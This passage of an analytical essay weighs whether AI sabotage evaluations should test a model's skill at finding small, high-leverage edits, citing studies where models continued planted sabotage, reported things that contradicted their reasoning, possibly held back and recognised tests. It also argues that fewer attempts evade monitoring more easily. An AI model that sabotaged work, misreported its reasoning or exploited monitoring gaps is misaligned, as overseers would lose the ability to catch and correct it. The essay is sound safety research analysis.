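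The best reason for thinking that these evaluations leave something out is that sabotage is harder to catch when it takes fewer attempts, though no source seems to give this reason. In February, Anthropic argued that catching even a small share of sabotage attempts would probably be enough, because its staff would then look for the others. Suppose monitoring has a 10 percent chance of catching each attempt, independently of the rest. A plan that takes 30 attempts then has a 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent, chance of going completely unnoticed, compared with 90 percent for a plan that takes one.

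The safety argument depends heavily on how many edits a model would need. A model that is good at finding small edits with large consequences needs fewer, and none of the tests Anthropic describes measures that number. Anthropic could reply that a model would fail many times before it succeeded once. That may well be true of models that make frequent mistakes, but it becomes less true as models become more reliable.

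### Skill and willingness

The validity of these evaluations depends in practice on controls, baselines and scoring, but a more basic objection is that testers should perhaps measure willingness (propensity) instead of skill. Most accountants know how to falsify a set of books, but very few do it. If AI agents never sabotage anything, their skill at it hardly matters. Anthropic's reports tend to support this view. In February the company was reassured by a likely lack of propensity on nearly every route, and for government decisions it considered this "largely sufficient to rule out risk".

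The British government's AI Security Institute ran the most detailed recent tests. In its paper *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026), Robert Kirk, Alexandra Souly and others tested four Claude models in 297 scenarios. Each model played a research agent inside an AI company and had to complete a whole task without human help. Some of the research would have threatened the model's own continued operation. After discounting a few false alarms by the AI judge, the researchers found no unprompted sabotage.

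The researchers also tested whether a model would correct or continue sabotage that had already begun. They had another model write realistic records of an agent starting to undermine a piece of research, cut the records off at various points, and gave them to the tested model as its own history. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent and a preview of Opus 4.7 in none.

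What Mythos Preview told the user didn't match its reasoning in 65 percent of the cases where it continued and the record included reasoning about sabotage. The figure was between 5 and 8 percent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The institute doesn't know why Mythos Preview was so different.

Agents do sometimes take over each other's work, so the situation is realistic enough to matter, but it is less direct evidence about ordinary use than the unprompted tests. The zero for Opus 4.7 may also be less impressive than it looks, because Kirk and colleagues found that this model remarked unusually often, without prompting, that it might be in a test. They add that all the models sometimes completed only part of a task, which could be ordinary failure or deliberate holding back.

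Google DeepMind's Gemini models misbehaved slightly more often in a different set of tests, in about 2 to 3 percent of runs. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) put them in 17 simulated jobs that gave them a reason to commit sabotage. Much of the misbehaviour was what the researchers call overeagerness, meaning that the model played a role or pursued its goal too zealously. When the researchers made the simulations more realistic and removed the nudges towards misbehaviour, the rate fell almost to zero.

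People usually worry that a model will behave better in a test than in real life. Lindner and colleagues' results suggest that an artificial test can also make a model look worse than it is, because some of the apparent sabotage is play-acting. However, one of the two things they changed was to remove nudges toward misbehaviour, so it isn't surprising that the models misbehaved less. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, collected simulated cases in which agents covertly changed code, assisted fraud and mislabelled records to affect what happened later. These cases show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

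Together, these tests are decent evidence that the models rarely sabotage work of their own accord. They don't show what happens when a person asks for a harmful edit, because the model then needs the skill but no inclination to sabotage. Refusals may help, but a model can hardly refuse to find the most important clause in a contract, since honest lawyers ask for that every day.

A low rate of sabotage is also less reassuring when one edit can cause serious harm. If a model sabotaged a random 1 percent of tasks, a tester who ran 297 unrelated tasks once each would still have about a 5 percent chance of seeing no sabotage. At a rate of 0.1 percent, the tester would see none about three times in four, while a company running a million similar tasks could expect a thousand cases. The tests can't rule out rates that low, and a model that chose its edits well would need only one of the thousand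 to go undetected.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise the test. UK AISI found that all four models could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked to. Newer models seem to be even more aware. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43 percent of its audit records that Claude Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. Cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

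According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August report treats the risk from each kind of misalignment as the product of three terms: the probability that it occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that nobody prevents. Mowshowitz accepts this formula as true by definition, but points out that it helps only if people can measure the terms. A model's willingness to cause harm affects the first term. Its skill at finding small edits with large consequences affects the other two, because a well-placed edit does more damage and a small one may be harder to catch. The other two terms still matter because testers can show at best that the first is small, not that it is zero.

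The objection is therefore a good reason to test willingness first in agents that work unsupervised, but a poor reason not to test skill. It barely applies when the danger comes from a person who has a model and permission to edit.

### Whether a test would help more than it harms

People who look after important documents have the most to gain from a test. An office that drafts laws could use a model to find the definitions on which everything else depends, and have a second person check every change to them. An auditor with time to read 50 pages out of 5,000 could use one to find the pages where an error would do the most harm, and read those first. Both would need to know how well the model does this before relying on it, and a test would measure that. These benefits are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured whether checking the passages a model picks out reduces the number of harmful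 edits that get through.

The danger is that an attacker can use the same list to choose where to strike. AI companies have faced this problem for some time with software vulnerabilities, because a model that finds a flaw for a program's owner can also find it for a thief. Anthropic has responded by selling the same model in two versions. In June 2026 it released Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards that pass requests on some topics to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A small group of defenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted.

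Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes block harmless requests, though it expected them to act in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. In September it relaxed them. According to the Anthropic system card, Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, but the safeguards still block other risky requests. By November, organisations doing security or biomedical work could apply for the less restricted model through verification programmes (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

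The company that restricted this skill in June has since decided that the search for flaws in code, at least, should be open to everyone. Defenders can search their own code before an attacker does and repair what they find. It is hard to judge so soon whether the decision was right. The two new flaws that agents found in the SCONE-bench project show both the benefit and the risk, since an outsider rescued the money in one case and a thief took some in the other.

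The comparison between software and documents is imperfect, and no source seems to have examined it in detail. Software owners can often publish a repair within days, whereas the Australian citizenship crisis lasted about 18 months, and neither party to a contract can normally correct it alone. In that respect, finding weak points in laws and contracts is more dangerous than finding them in code. But an attacker can exploit a software flaw from anywhere, while making a high-leverage edit requires access to the text. A list of a contract's most sensitive clauses would therefore be far more useful to the other side's lawyer than to somebody who can't change them.

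Publishing a test's best answers could spread the skill, and training models on its tasks could too. Extra training made Thomson Reuters' model better at finding errors in contracts, for example. Running a test once, in private, doesn't teach a model anything unless someone later trains on the results.

Validity and safety conflict when testing this skill. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence on how well its model could conceal things for not relying on strong methods of drawing out ability, such as extra training. The criticism is fair, but following METR's advice for high-leverage edits would mean training a model to be good at making them. Even if the developer kept that copy offline and deleted it afterwards, the training would still have produced a dangerous model.

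Testers could avoid most of this risk by using harmless substitutes. They can ask a model for the smallest change that flips a prediction about an invented person, or for the line in a made-up set of rules that the most other lines depend on. A private test on invented documents would probably do more good than harm, but publishing a collection of the most damaging edits to real guidelines or contracts would probably be harmful overall. A good score on invented documents is, however, weaker evidence of how a model would perform on real ones.

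### Alternatives to a separate test

The easiest alternative is to extend existing sabotage evaluations. In most of these, the tester chooses the sabotage or at least builds the opportunity for it. Testers could sometimes give the model a whole project instead, ask it where a small change would matter most, and compare its answer with an expert's. This would measure the skill where catastrophic harm is most plausible, without requiring a new category in any framework.

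Evaluators outside the companies might also be able to add such a question. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from misaligned AI agents inside these companies, in particular the risk of a "rogue deployment". An assessment of a whole company can cover who checks an edit and what depends on it, which a benchmark can't. But this kind of work concerns AI developers, so it would reveal nothing about a hospital or a land registry.

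Another possibility is to test the reviewers. In one experiment, nearly all the developers missed an agent's sabotage. An organisation that found the same problem among its own staff could act on it at once, whether it was worried about AI agents, dishonest employees or honest mistakes. It wouldn't have to estimate anyone's skill at sabotage or willingness to attempt it. But the result depends on the flaws planted for the test. If they are easier to notice than the ones a skilled attacker would choose, the test will overstate the reviewers' ability. Planting realistic flaws takes someone who is good at high-leverage edits, so a serious test of reviewers requires some of the same skill and raises some of the same worries about misuse.

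Stronger integrity checks, such as hash chains, work without any measure of how well models find small edits with large consequences. Against unauthorised edits, they are almost certainly a better use of money than measuring that skill, but they don't solve the harder problem of edits by people and agents who have permission to edit.

Organisations can also make less depend on any one line, as Anthropic does with its policy of not relying heavily on a single experiment. A hospital's software could ask for confirmation whenever a dose is ten times the usual one, which would have flagged the 80 units of insulin even if no one knew how the extra zero got there. Such measures don't make edits easier to spot in general, but they limit the harm the worst edits can do. They also require knowing which lines matter most. A pharmacist can decide that for a short list of drug doses, but people may well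 need a model's help with a large program or a body of law, and they would then want to know how good the model is at identifying those lines.
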